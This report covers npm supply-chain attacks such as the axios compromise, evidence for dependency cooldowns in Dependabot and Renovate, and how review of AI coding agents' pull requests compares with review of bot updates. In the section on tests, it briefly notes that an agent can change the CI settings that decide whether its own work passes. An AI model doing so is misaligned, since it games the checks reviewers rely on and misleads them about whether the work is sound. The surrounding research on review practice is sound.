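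On September 8, 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of 18 npm packages, according to Wiz's *qix npm package supply chain compromise* (2025). The packages included chalk, which colors terminal text, and debug, which prints diagnostic messages. The added code redirected cryptocurrency payments in web apps that included it. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* and Palo Alto Networks' *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack Puts Billions of Weekly Downloads at Risk* both say the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. Malicious versions of the duckdb packages, published from a second compromised account, were available for 7 to 9 hours, according to Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025).

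GitHub points out that two hours is more than enough time for an update bot to open a pull request, but doesn't say how many pull requests bots opened for these packages.

The evidence for axios is much better. *Re* (Solar Designer, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes the timeline that the axios maintainer published afterwards. The table combines that timeline with the bot activity that GitGuardian found in public repositories.

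| Time on March 31, 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:21 | The attacker publishes axios 1.14.1 |
| About 00:25 | Dependabot makes the first known change to a public repository |
| About 01:00 | The attacker publishes axios 0.30.4, and outsiders first detect the compromise |
| About 01:16 | JHipster's workflow merges the malicious update |
| 01:38 | An axios collaborator alerts users and contacts npm |
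| 03:15 | npm removes both versions |

Version 1.14.1 was therefore available for just under three hours, and 0.30.4 for a little over two.

GitGuardian found at least 895 public repositories with a change that moved axios to a malicious version, and could still examine 527 of the changes. Of these, 313 went directly to a branch and 214 came as pull requests. Dependabot opened 111 of the pull requests, Renovate 30 and other bots 13, so bot pull requests made up 29% of the 527 changes. The bots' share may be higher, because Renovate can also push updates without a pull request.

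Some projects may have run the malicious code without merging it. In *Axios Supply-Chain Attack*, a warning sent that morning, Straßberger (2026) named the login server Authelia as a project whose automatic updates might have run the code in CI.

The first infections probably came from ordinary installations, which a cooldown in Dependabot or Renovate wouldn't have prevented. VentureBeat reports that the security company Huntress detected the first infections 89 seconds after publication, and at least 135 compromised systems among its customers. The first bot change GitGuardian found came a few minutes after those initial infections.

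### How cooldowns work

A cooldown sets a minimum age for a release. If a library publishes a new version on Monday morning and the cooldown is three days, the bot can't propose it until Thursday morning. If the registry removes the version on Monday afternoon, the bot never proposes it.

Renovate introduced its waiting period option in 2019, originally called stabilityDays. The aim was to avoid broken builds, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours of release, and a project that had already adopted the withdrawn version might no longer build.

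Dependabot gained a cooldown option in July 2025, mainly for security. Teams can set one general delay or separate delays for major, minor and patch updates, and can exempt particular dependencies. On July 14, 2026, GitHub made a three-day delay the default for version updates in every package system Dependabot supports (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Teams can change the delay or turn it off. Security updates still open immediately.

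Package installers have added waiting periods too. Yarn and pnpm, two alternatives to npm, did so in September 2025, according to Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026). The programmer Willison lists later additions, including pip for Python in January 2026 and npm in February. These settings can also stop a developer from installing a new release by hand, which a bot's cooldown can't do. But they work only where someone has configured them or the tool has a default, so an installation outside a configured project can bypass the wait.

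### How much a wait changes the odds

Suppose a malicious release is available for *w* hours and a bot checks for updates every *T* hours, starting at a random time. Without a cooldown, the chance that a check finds the release is:

P(found) = min(1, *w* / *T*)

For a two-hour release and a daily check, this is 2/24, or about 8%. With a cooldown of *c* hours, the bot can propose the release only if it is still available after *c* hours, so the chance becomes:

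P(found) = min(1, max(0, *w* − *c*) / *T*)

A three-day cooldown sets *c* to 72, so a release removed within three days cannot reach the project through the bot's version updates.

| Time the release is available | Daily check, no wait | Weekly check, no wait | Daily check, three-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (chalk and debug) | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| 2.9 hours (axios 1.14.1) | 12% | 2% | 0% |
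| 2.5 days | 100% | 36% | 0% |
| 5 weeks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even an 8% chance per project would expose many projects if the library is popular. If 10,000 projects used the library and checked daily at random times, about 830 would get a pull request for the malicious version. Weekly checks would cut this to about 120, and a three-day wait would cut it to zero.

With a three-day cooldown, Dependabot couldn't have proposed the malicious axios release to JHipster until 69 hours after npm had removed it. JHipster could have kept its auto-merge workflow and still avoided the release. Unlike waiting to merge an open pull request, a cooldown also delays the first CI run.

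### How long malicious releases last

*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed available for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest known time was 2.5 days.

A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases. A seven-day wait would have kept out 40, and the removal time of the other is unknown. A three-day wait would have kept out the same 40, since none of them lasted more than 2.5 days. The five releases that could have outlasted a one-day wait came from only two of the 12 attacks.

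These figures probably overstate the protection against malicious releases in general. Santos-Grueiro included only documented attacks with stolen credentials, which leaves out any attacks that nobody has discovered. The sample also includes only one or two packages from some large campaigns.

The figure is lower for a smaller and more varied set of attacks. In November 2025, the security engineer William Woodruff reviewed ten attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. Woodruff wrote that a 14-day wait would have prevented all but one, as quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025). The ten included a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, that took five weeks to find.

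GitHub cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents from 2018 to 2026 and says a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. It chose three days to balance avoiding these releases against delaying legitimate ones, and because users of other tools had settled on similar periods. The evidence supports waiting a few days better than it supports waiting exactly three.

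### Who adopted cooldowns before the default

Of the 1,462 popular repositories in the September 2026 cooldown study, 135 (9.2%) set a cooldown between July 2025 and April 2026. The largest monthly increases came in March and April 2026, around the time of the axios attack, though the study can't show that the attack caused them.

Two researchers read the commit messages, pull requests and linked discussions to classify each repository's reason:

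| Reason for adopting a cooldown | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Warning from an automated security checker | 43 |
| Other security reasons | 32 |
| Security and maintenance together | 8 |
| Maintenance, such as fewer pull requests | 6 |
| Copied from a shared configuration | 3 |
| Unknown | 43 |

Security was at least part of the reason in 83 of the 92 cases with a known reason, and the only reason in 75. The eight mixed cases include general wording about stability, so 83 may be slightly too high. The checkers' role suggests many teams adopted a cooldown because a tool prompted them to, not because they had studied the risk.

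The most common general delay was seven days, used in 157 of 244 cases (64%). The rest ranged from two to 42 days. The study counted settings separately for each package system in a repository, and fewer than 10% of these configurations had a separate delay for major, minor or patch updates. Teams that later changed the general delay always raised it, from three or four days to seven.

No repository had abandoned cooldowns altogether by the end of April. Three repositories belonging to Homebrew, a package manager for macOS and Linux, removed theirs while investigating why Dependabot wasn't opening pull requests, then restored them. Ten months is a short time to judge whether teams will keep a setting, but there was no sign that the delay itself bothered them.

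Adopters tended to be larger and busier projects:

| | Adopters | Non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Median contributors | 360 | 179 |
| Median Dependabot pull requests | 54 | 19 |
| Median dependencies | 187 | 91.5 |
| Median merge time | 10.9 hours | 19.2 hours |
| Owned by an organization | 88.1% | 68.7% |
| Published a security policy | 54.8% | 34.4% |
| Used GitHub's auto-merge on a Dependabot pull request | 20.0% | 13.4% |

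In a regression that adjusted for the other characteristics, repositories with more contributors, more Dependabot pull requests or a security policy were still more likely to adopt a cooldown. An increase of one standard deviation in pull requests, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 1.85 times the odds of adoption. Repositories written mainly in Go, Java or TypeScript were less likely to adopt a cooldown than those written mainly in Python. The number of dependencies had no clear association with adoption after this adjustment.

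Projects that adopted a cooldown merged faster, but merge time had no clear association with adoption after adjustment. The difference in auto-merge use wasn't statistically significant even before adjustment. Going by the percentages, about 27 of the 205 repositories that had used auto-merge (13%) set a cooldown at some point. Most of the projects that could merge a malicious update without human review therefore had no Dependabot cooldown when the axios attack happened. Dependabot now applies a cooldown unless a project opts out.

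The study notes that its findings are not evidence that cooldowns prevent incidents. Researchers could test this by checking whether repositories with a cooldown were less likely to receive the malicious axios update than similar repositories without one.

### Fixes arrive later

A cooldown also delays good releases. GitHub exempts security updates from the cooldown, but this only partly solves the problem, because Dependabot can treat an update as a security update only after someone has published an advisory.

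Many security fixes come out before their advisories, and some come out with no mention of a vulnerability. Hasan and colleagues classified 361 of 832 fixes in Maven libraries (43%) as silent, meaning that the fix came with no public information about the vulnerability. Bots treat a fix released before its advisory as an ordinary version update, so the cooldown applies.

The added delay is small compared with the time most projects take. Even for the Maven projects with Dependabot version updates, adding three days would raise the median only from 10.4 days to 13.4. If an advisory appears during the wait, Dependabot can open a security update at once. GitHub warns that this works only if a team has turned on security updates, which require Dependabot alerts and the dependency graph (GitHub's record of a project's dependencies).

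A three-day delay matters more when attackers already know about a flaw. A public bug report or pull request may describe the flaw before the fix is released, even if no advisory exists. Teams that want every fix for a dependency immediately can exempt it from the waiting period, and a few in the cooldown study did this for security-critical libraries such as cryptographic packages.

Security updates are exempt from the cooldown, so they may install a release that is only minutes old. The blogger insanitybit argues that attackers could exploit this. Removing the exemption would prevent this but delay fixes for vulnerabilities that are already public, which is probably worse for most projects.

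A waiting period also delays ordinary bug fixes. Studies of merge lag won't include this delay, because the wait comes before the bot opens the pull request.

### Someone has to try a release first

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that a cooldown works only because other people install new releases first and suffer the consequences. If everyone waited a week, problems that appear only in use would stay hidden until everyone installed the release at the same time.

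Supporters reply that security companies and automated scanners can examine a release without using it in a project. The axios case gives this some support. Outsiders detected the compromise about 40 minutes after the first malicious release, and the security company StepSecurity says it reported both versions to npm. But at least 135 systems were compromised before npm removed the packages. In the xz case, someone found the compromise after noticing that a system was running more slowly than expected, and a scanner might have taken longer to find it.

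It's also unlikely that everyone will wait. Datadog found that half of the organizations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Some will keep doing so because they need a new feature, haven't configured a wait or install packages by hand. Cooldowns are more effective for those who use them when others don't wait, but that doesn't make the arrangement fairer.

The free-rider essay instead proposes an upload queue, in which a registry would accept a new release but wait before letting the public install it. During that time, scanners and volunteers could examine the release, and the registry could notify all the package's maintainers. A maintainer who hadn't authorized the release could then stop it. Debian, a Linux distribution, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" version.

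A queue would protect even developers who have never heard of cooldowns. But it would delay urgent fixes for everyone, so the registry would need a way to approve some releases early. The essay suggests charging companies for faster reviews. Developers can use cooldowns without waiting for registries to agree on a queue, and the two measures catch much the same attacks.

### Slow-acting backdoors

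A cooldown can't stop malicious code that remains undiscovered until after the wait. The xz backdoor went undiscovered for five weeks, longer than a three-day or 14-day wait. GitHub acknowledges that cooldowns do little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. Datadog says cooldowns also don't help with accidental vulnerabilities, which can remain in a package for years.

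Attackers may also adapt to cooldowns. The incidents that support cooldowns happened when most projects could adopt a release immediately, so attackers had little reason to wait. insanitybit argues that it is therefore impossible to say how well cooldowns would work if they became standard. Datadog expects some attackers to delay the harmful behavior until the cooldown ends, and says that code that doesn't run during installation takes longer to discover.

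This is a good reason to expect less protection in future than the 40 out of 41 figure suggests. But a patient attacker still has to get past several days of scanning without the legitimate maintainers noticing a release they didn't make. Many attacks that use stolen credentials would probably fail at that stage.

insanitybit would prefer to fix the underlying weaknesses, for example with stronger account security, verifiable records of who published a release, and limits on what a package can do during installation. Santos-Grueiro's study tests one measure of this kind, an optional pnpm setting that refuses a release if the evidence of how it was published is weaker than for an earlier release. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, compared with 36 for a one-day wait. It also stopped 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages from installing at their latest version, mostly because of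 one legitimate security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

The setting flagged all five releases that a one-day wait might have let through, so using both would have covered the whole sample. But Santos-Grueiro estimates that the attackers could have evaded the setting in 15 of the 17 cases.

### The case for turning Dependabot off

A team could avoid fast-moving malicious releases by not having a bot propose updates at all. Valsorda recommends this in *Turn Dependabot Off*, mainly for projects written in Go. The proposal replaces Dependabot with two automatic daily jobs:

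1. A vulnerability scanner called govulncheck uses reachability analysis to filter out irrelevant alerts.
2. CI runs the project's tests with the latest version of every dependency, without changing the versions the project uses.

The team then updates its dependencies on its own schedule, such as when it starts work on a new release. If an update breaks something, the daily tests reveal it early, while harmless updates require no attention. Malicious code may reach CI but won't reach users unless the team later adopts the release. Valsorda also recommends isolating the test job from the rest of the system, since the daily tests have no waiting period.

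This removes nearly all the pull requests. It also filters out irrelevant updates, which cooldowns only delay. In Valsorda's example of a one-line fix, Dependabot sent an alert even to a repository that didn't import the affected part of the library. The scanner would not have flagged that repository.

The plan depends on good vulnerability data and on tests that can detect a breaking change. Go's database records which functions each vulnerability affects. A scanner can't filter alerts as precisely for a language without such detailed records.

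Scanners also can't warn about a vulnerability before it appears in their data, whereas a routine update may bring the fix earlier. But only about 15% of the fix adoptions that Hasan and colleagues observed came before the vulnerability was publicly listed. For most of the others, a precise alert might have led to a faster fix than routine maintenance did.

The larger danger is that a team turns Dependabot off and doesn't replace it. In the Maven data, projects with no sign of Dependabot took roughly ten times as long to adopt fixes as those with version updates. Hasan and colleagues didn't identify projects that used a scanner and daily tests instead, so this comparison doesn't test Valsorda's plan. For a team that wouldn't maintain both the scanner and the daily tests, keeping Dependabot with a cooldown and less frequent checks is probably safer.

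## How far does this record predict the handling of AI-written changes?

The record with dependency bots predicts some of what reviewers do with AI-written changes. At one company where AI tripled the number of pull requests, people approved more of them without comment, and AI tools took over much of the reviewing. GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open, much as Dependabot limits its own. But AI-written changes are usually larger than version updates. They are also usually specific to one project, so a team can't wait for other users to try them first. And in public projects, the share of merged AI-written pull requests that nobody had reviewed fell between mid-2025 and early 2026, the opposite of what the record suggests.

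### The argument from precedent

The case for treating dependency bots as a precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Dependency bots sent changes faster than people could read them.
2. Reviewers responded by relying on tests, batching updates, automating approval or switching the bot off.
3. AI-written changes resemble the bots' changes in the respects that matter.
4. Reviewers will therefore respond to AI-written changes in the same ways.

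The first premise holds for the dependency code that an update brings in, but not for the update's diff, which is usually short enough to read in minutes. The diff of an AI-written change contains the new code itself, so a reviewer who skips the diff has read none of that code.

The evidence for the second premise is good, but the more drastic responses, automating approval and dropping the bot, were uncommon. Some teams also made the bot wait before it proposed a release, a response the premise leaves out.

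The third premise is the weakest.

### A bot that changed real code

A refactoring bot, which restructures code without changing what it does, falls between Dependabot and an AI coding agent. In *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot*, Wyrich, Hebig and colleagues (2020) ran one for 41 days in a project built by 11 software engineering students. A code checker flagged problems such as unused parameters, and the bot fixed them and opened pull requests by itself.

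At first the bot opened one pull request a day. After 11 days, only two students had dealt with any of them. The researchers then restricted the bot to Tuesdays and Thursdays, when the team met, and to four open pull requests at a time. The bot then opened only three more, largely because it kept reaching the limit. The students merged ten of the 14 pull requests, rejected none and left four open. In two of those four, the bot had removed a parameter that the code should have been using. These changes accidentally exposed a bug, and the students kept both pull requests open as a reminder.

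In interviews, the students said they were no more critical of the bot than of each other. Few felt responsible for reviewing its work, though they also had trouble finding reviewers for their own. Their most common request by far was for someone to take charge of the bot's pull requests. Like Dependabot's users, they also wanted the bot to group its changes, and one wished it could explain why it had made a particular change.

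The response therefore didn't change much when the bot edited real code instead of version numbers, at least for one student team reviewing small changes that it trusted not to alter the program's behavior. But the students worried that the bot might propose simple changes for so long that nobody would properly review a riskier one.

### How alike are the changes?

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) compared agents, people and bots directly. The study covers 349,156 pull requests, opened between January 2025 and May 2026, that changed infrastructure code, the files that specify a system's servers, networks and access rights. Some agents were openly credited. Others were identified only by traces in the commits, because a developer or another account had opened the pull request. The study therefore misses agents that left no trace.

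| Feature | Dependency bots | AI coding agents | Measured or argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of diff | Median of 26 lines in one file | Median of 247 lines in seven files (credited) or 302 in eight (uncredited) | Measured |
| Novelty | 88.2% are version upgrades | Under 3% are upgrades; 20% to 34% create new infrastructure | Measured |
| Repetition across projects | Many projects receive the same update | Usually written for one project | Argued |
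| Other users who try it first | Usually many | Usually none | Argued |
| Ease of reversal | Usually easy: restore the old version | Depends on the change | Partly measured |
| Author can answer questions | Obeys a few fixed commands | The agent or the person using it can reply | Partly measured |

The agents' median pull request was about four times as large as people's, which was 71 lines. The gap was smaller at the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, where the medians were 66 lines for AI-written pull requests and 41 for others. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 39.9% of the agents' pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of people's. Reviewers wanted dependency bots to batch updates, but batching helps less when reviewers have to read every change.

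Tests are less useful for checking changes that add new behavior. A version update should leave a project's behavior unchanged, and the existing tests check for that. They can't check a new feature, and the agent often writes the new tests itself. An agent can even change the CI settings that determine whether its own work passes. This argument is based on how tests work, and none of these studies compared how many faults tests miss in AI-written changes and in version updates.

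Compatibility scores and cooldowns, the next two rows of the table, both work because other people test or examine a release first. But an AI-written change normally exists only in the project that receives it, so waiting three days to merge it produces no new information unless someone on the team examines it in that time.

Agents also update dependencies, so other projects have already tried some of the changes they make. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in agents' pull requests, and 25.5% were version updates. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.46% of the time, more often than people did. A patched version was already available in 86.58% of those cases, so agents don't always use what other users have learned.

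Ease of reversal is harder to compare. A team can usually undo a version update by restoring the old version number, though this is harder if other code has come to depend on a new feature. Barrak and colleagues estimated that 0.3% of bots' pull requests would or might destroy something that holds data, such as a database, compared with 1.6% for credited agents, 4.5% for uncredited agents and 8.5% for people. They treat these figures as tentative because their validation sample contained only three such cases. The agents' changes were probably riskier to apply than the bots', but there is no sign that they were riskier than people's.

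Reviewers can ask agents questions, which is an advantage, and they use it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that in projects where both people and agents open pull requests, 25.9% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix an error, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less. They gave more weight to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI than to the usual signs of an author's standing. Neither study measured whether an agent's answers help reviewers find mistakes.

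The third premise does not hold for size and novelty, which researchers have measured. It probably also does not hold for whether other people try the change first, the difference that matters most for cooldowns and compatibility scores.

### How often developers merge them

Barrak and colleagues' merge rates put agents much closer to people than to bots:

| Author | Pull requests | Merged | Difference from people in the same repository |
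|---|---|---|---|
| People | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| Bots | 111,192 | 51.8% | −29.9 points |
| Agents, uncredited | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Agents, credited | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

The last column also adjusts for the size of the change, the infrastructure tool and the month. Uncredited agents have the highest merge rate overall but a slightly lower one than people within the same repository. The two results differ because developers use these agents mostly in repositories where people's own pull requests also have a higher merge rate (86.2%, compared with 75.6% elsewhere).

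The bots' merge rate is low mainly because many of their pull requests are superseded. An estimated 69.6% of the unmerged ones had been superseded, and maintainers had explicitly rejected only 1.4%. Leaving out the superseded ones would raise the bots' merge rate to roughly 78%, about the same as people's. This figure is rough because Barrak and colleagues estimated the reasons from a smaller sample, using an AI model's labels that they corrected with a human audit. But it is the best evidence so far that developers refuse few of the bots' updates, at least for infrastructure code.

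The reasons for not merging agents' pull requests are mostly unknown. No stated reason could be found for 54.0% of the uncredited ones and 75.4% of the credited ones.

Agents did worst at version upgrades, the kind of change Dependabot and Renovate specialize in. Their merge rate for upgrades was about 12 percentage points below that of people making upgrades in the same repository. For most other kinds of change, uncredited agents came within three points of people. Two of the researchers read 20 of the unmerged agent upgrades. Of the ten by uncredited agents, automation had closed four for inactivity and newer updates had replaced three. Agents' upgrades may therefore go unmerged for some of the same reasons as Dependabot's.

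Sayagh (2025), in *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, found a related pattern in 3,180 pull requests by GitHub's agent, Copilot. Developers were more likely to merge a pull request when the task description was short and well defined, and less likely when the description mentioned outside dependencies.

Merge rates differ widely between agents, and they also differ by who submits the work. In *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), developers merged 81.6% of bug-fix pull requests from OpenAI's Codex but only about 42% of those from Copilot and 43% of those from Cognition's Devin. In Barrak and colleagues' data, the merge rate for Copilot's work was 86.6% when a developer submitted it and 70.3% when Copilot opened the pull request itself. Developers may submit only the work they have already checked, so this difference doesn't show that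 reviewers are biased against agents.

A merged pull request from an agent may have needed revision first. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), an earlier study of the agent Claude Code found that developers merged most of its pull requests but revised nearly half of those before merging. Dependabot's updates seldom need revision.

### Who reviews them

In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 28.9% of agents' pull requests and 34.5% of people's. The share was 61.4% across all 33,596 agent pull requests, but that total includes projects with no human pull requests, so it overstates how often agents' work goes unreviewed relative to people's.

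AI tools did much of the reviewing for both agents' and people's pull requests. A person took part in reviewing 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of people's. But people reviewed without AI much less often when an agent had written the change.

Human review of agents' pull requests has also changed quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers pull requests from 2,860 public repositories through February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

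Merging slowed over the same period. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, while the median for people's pull requests rose from about five hours to eight. Agents' pull requests now take about as long to merge as the routine Dependabot updates that He et al. studied, although the agents' usually contain far more code to read.

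*Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) examined agent pull requests from June and July 2025 that changed both a program and the files used to test or deploy it. Of those that developers merged, between 43% and 56% had no outside review, and the median merge time for these was under 31 minutes. The reviewed ones typically took between 16 and 50 hours. The study covers only the start of the period in which Agarwal and colleagues saw unreviewed merges become less common, which helps explain the high share without review.

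The remaining reviews may or may not count as independent, depending on how one classifies the developer who instructed the agent. Agarwal and colleagues treat this developer as the author. The table gives their averages across projects for the whole period, which is why the share with no review is higher than the 12% for February 2026.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
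|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the developer who requested a change counts as its author, someone else reviewed 25.4% of agents' pull requests and 48.0% of people's. The agents' figure rises to 65.5% if the agent counts as the author, because the developer's own review then counts as independent. Both ways of counting are defensible, but a developer who wants their requested change finished is probably a less critical reviewer than a colleague.

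Dependabot's updates seldom raise this problem, because nobody on the team asked for the particular change. That may be why responsibility for them is so often unclear. With an agent's pull request, one person usually has a reason to deal with it, which could explain some of the difference in merge rates.

### Do reviewers stop looking?

The students with the refactoring bot worried that a long run of good changes would make reviewers careless. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The data cover about seven months, ending in mid-2025. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, or, for finer detail, into tenths:

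| | Early reviews | Late reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, first and second half | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Approved, first and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Comments on the code per review, first and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for a review, first and second half | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories didn't rise over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits the pattern best. The longer wait probably means a longer queue, since the number of comments fell.

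Better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, but the study didn't measure code quality. Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the passage of time, and found that experience predicted approval but the date did not. However, reviewers gain experience as time passes, so this kind of analysis can't separate the two well. The pull requests stayed about the same size, which counts against the later ones being easier.

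A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), confirmed the rise in approvals but did not confirm a predicted decline in the effort reviewers put into wording their comments, so habituation remains only one plausible explanation. This work still comes closer to testing fatigue than anything published on Dependabot, because it follows the same reviewers over time.

The rise in approvals is compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that unreviewed merges became less common, because more pull requests can receive a review while experienced reviewers approve a larger share of those they review. The periods the two studies cover also barely overlap.

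### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* provides the clearest parallel with dependency bots. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, ten months after an order to double output, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and about 90% of pull requests carried a label crediting AI.

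Total volume rose 3.1-fold, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
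| Only silent approval from people | About 50% | About 50% |

Because the total grew 3.1-fold, the number of pull requests that a person reviewed more than doubled (3.1 × 68/89 ≈ 2.4), even though their share fell. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11 ≈ 9). The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

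Late in the period, the company also began approving some pull requests automatically after an AI review. This resembles the workflows that approve Dependabot's updates, except that an AI reviewer at least processes the new code.

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a defect may take months to appear, and developers may fix it without reverting the change that caused it. The researchers say their measures don't capture incidents or hard-to-maintain code.

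After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and drew about 9% more human comments. The number of review rounds was the same. In a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds than human-written code.

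It's unclear how well AI review can substitute for human review. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) covers 3,109 agent pull requests. The merge rate was 45.2% for those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68.4% for those that only people had reviewed. The gap suggests that an AI review often doesn't lead to a decision. It doesn't show that AI reviews are worse, because people may choose to review the more promising changes.

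This company had an official target, no limits on AI spending and many new projects. Its experience shows that developers can again automate approval, this time for AI-written changes, but one company is too little evidence to predict how common this will be.

### Limits on incoming pull requests

Maintainers can switch off a dependency bot with one change to a configuration file. AI agents often work on public projects through other people's accounts, so maintainers can't switch them off in the same way, but they can restrict the people who own those accounts.

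In June 2026, GitHub (2026) let projects cap how many pull requests a user without write access (permission to change the project's code directly) can have open at once. It cited a growing volume of contributions, including repeated low-quality ones. A user who reaches the cap can't open another pull request until one is closed or merged, but maintainers can exempt people they trust. GitHub extended the cap to whole organizations that August (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). Projects can also restrict pull requests to collaborators or turn them off, according to GitHub's *New release*.

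GitHub's cap resembles Dependabot's limit of five open version updates, but it protects a team less well because it applies to each person, while Dependabot's limit applies to the bot's total output in a project. If a project allows two open pull requests per person and 500 outsiders contribute, it could still have 1,000 open at once. The cap also doesn't affect developers with write access, so it would not have helped the company whose own staff tripled its volume.

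GitHub plans to relax its pull request limits automatically for people who have earned some trust. *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* mentions a previously merged pull request, account age and organization membership as possible signals. These describe the contributor rather than the change, so they may be little help in judging a pull request that an agent wrote under a trusted person's name.

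### Agents that repair failed updates

AI agents can now repair some of the code that a dependency update breaks. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, tested them on 203 real updates in five package systems. They started with 4,660 merged pull requests from dependency bots in which a person had also changed the code or tests. They then ran each project's tests in four states, and kept only the cases that gave these results:

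| State of the project | Required result |
|---|---|
| Original code | Pass |
| Updated dependency and new tests, but no repair | Fail |
| Updated dependency, new tests and the developer's repair | Pass |
| New tests and the repair, but the old dependency | Fail |

The second and third states show that the update broke something and that the repair fixed it. The fourth rules out repairs that would pass without the update. In one case, Dependabot updated glob, a library for finding files, from version 8.1.0 to 10.3.3. The search function had a different name in the new version, so a developer had to change the code that called it.

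Each agent received the old project and an instruction to make the update, but not the developer's repair or the new tests. The best of ten combinations of AI model and agent software, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, solved 100 of the 203 tasks, and the weakest solved 53. Agents often fixed some of the affected files and missed others. Luo and colleagues then wrote instructions for the agent to read the migration guides, search the whole project for affected code and test its changes. These instructions raised the best combination's score by 15.0%, to about 115 tasks. Agents can probably solve more of these tasks now, because newer models have come out since.

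Most dependency updates don't need a repair agent. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (Fan, Yin and Chen, 2026) presents a simple model that predicts which ones do, using only a pull request's title and signs that it was a dependency update. Of 497 updates, 72 needed a real repair, a higher share than normal because the researchers searched for words such as "fix". Sending the 99 highest-ranked updates to an agent would have covered 37 of the 72 repairs, or one for every 2.7 updates sent, compared with one for every 6.9 if the agent received them all.

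Fan and colleagues also took 60 of the updates and had an AI model judge which needed repair. It correctly identified only five of the 12 that did, and the simple model had already ranked four of those five among the 20 most likely to need repair. The researchers didn't test whether an agent could make the repairs. If an agent solved 49.3% of the 37 cases above, it would fix about 18 of the 72, or a quarter. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two different samples.

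A repaired update needs a different kind of review from an ordinary one because nobody else has tried the repair, even if other users have tried the new version of the library. The tests are also weaker evidence than in the experiment, where the agents' work had to pass tests that a developer had already adapted to the new version. A team that receives a repair from an agent may have only its old tests and any the agent adds. Even without a repair, an update that passes its checks can still be faulty. Luo and colleagues cite an automated dependency upgrade at Spotify that passed the company's existing safety checks, then failed after deployment and affected users.
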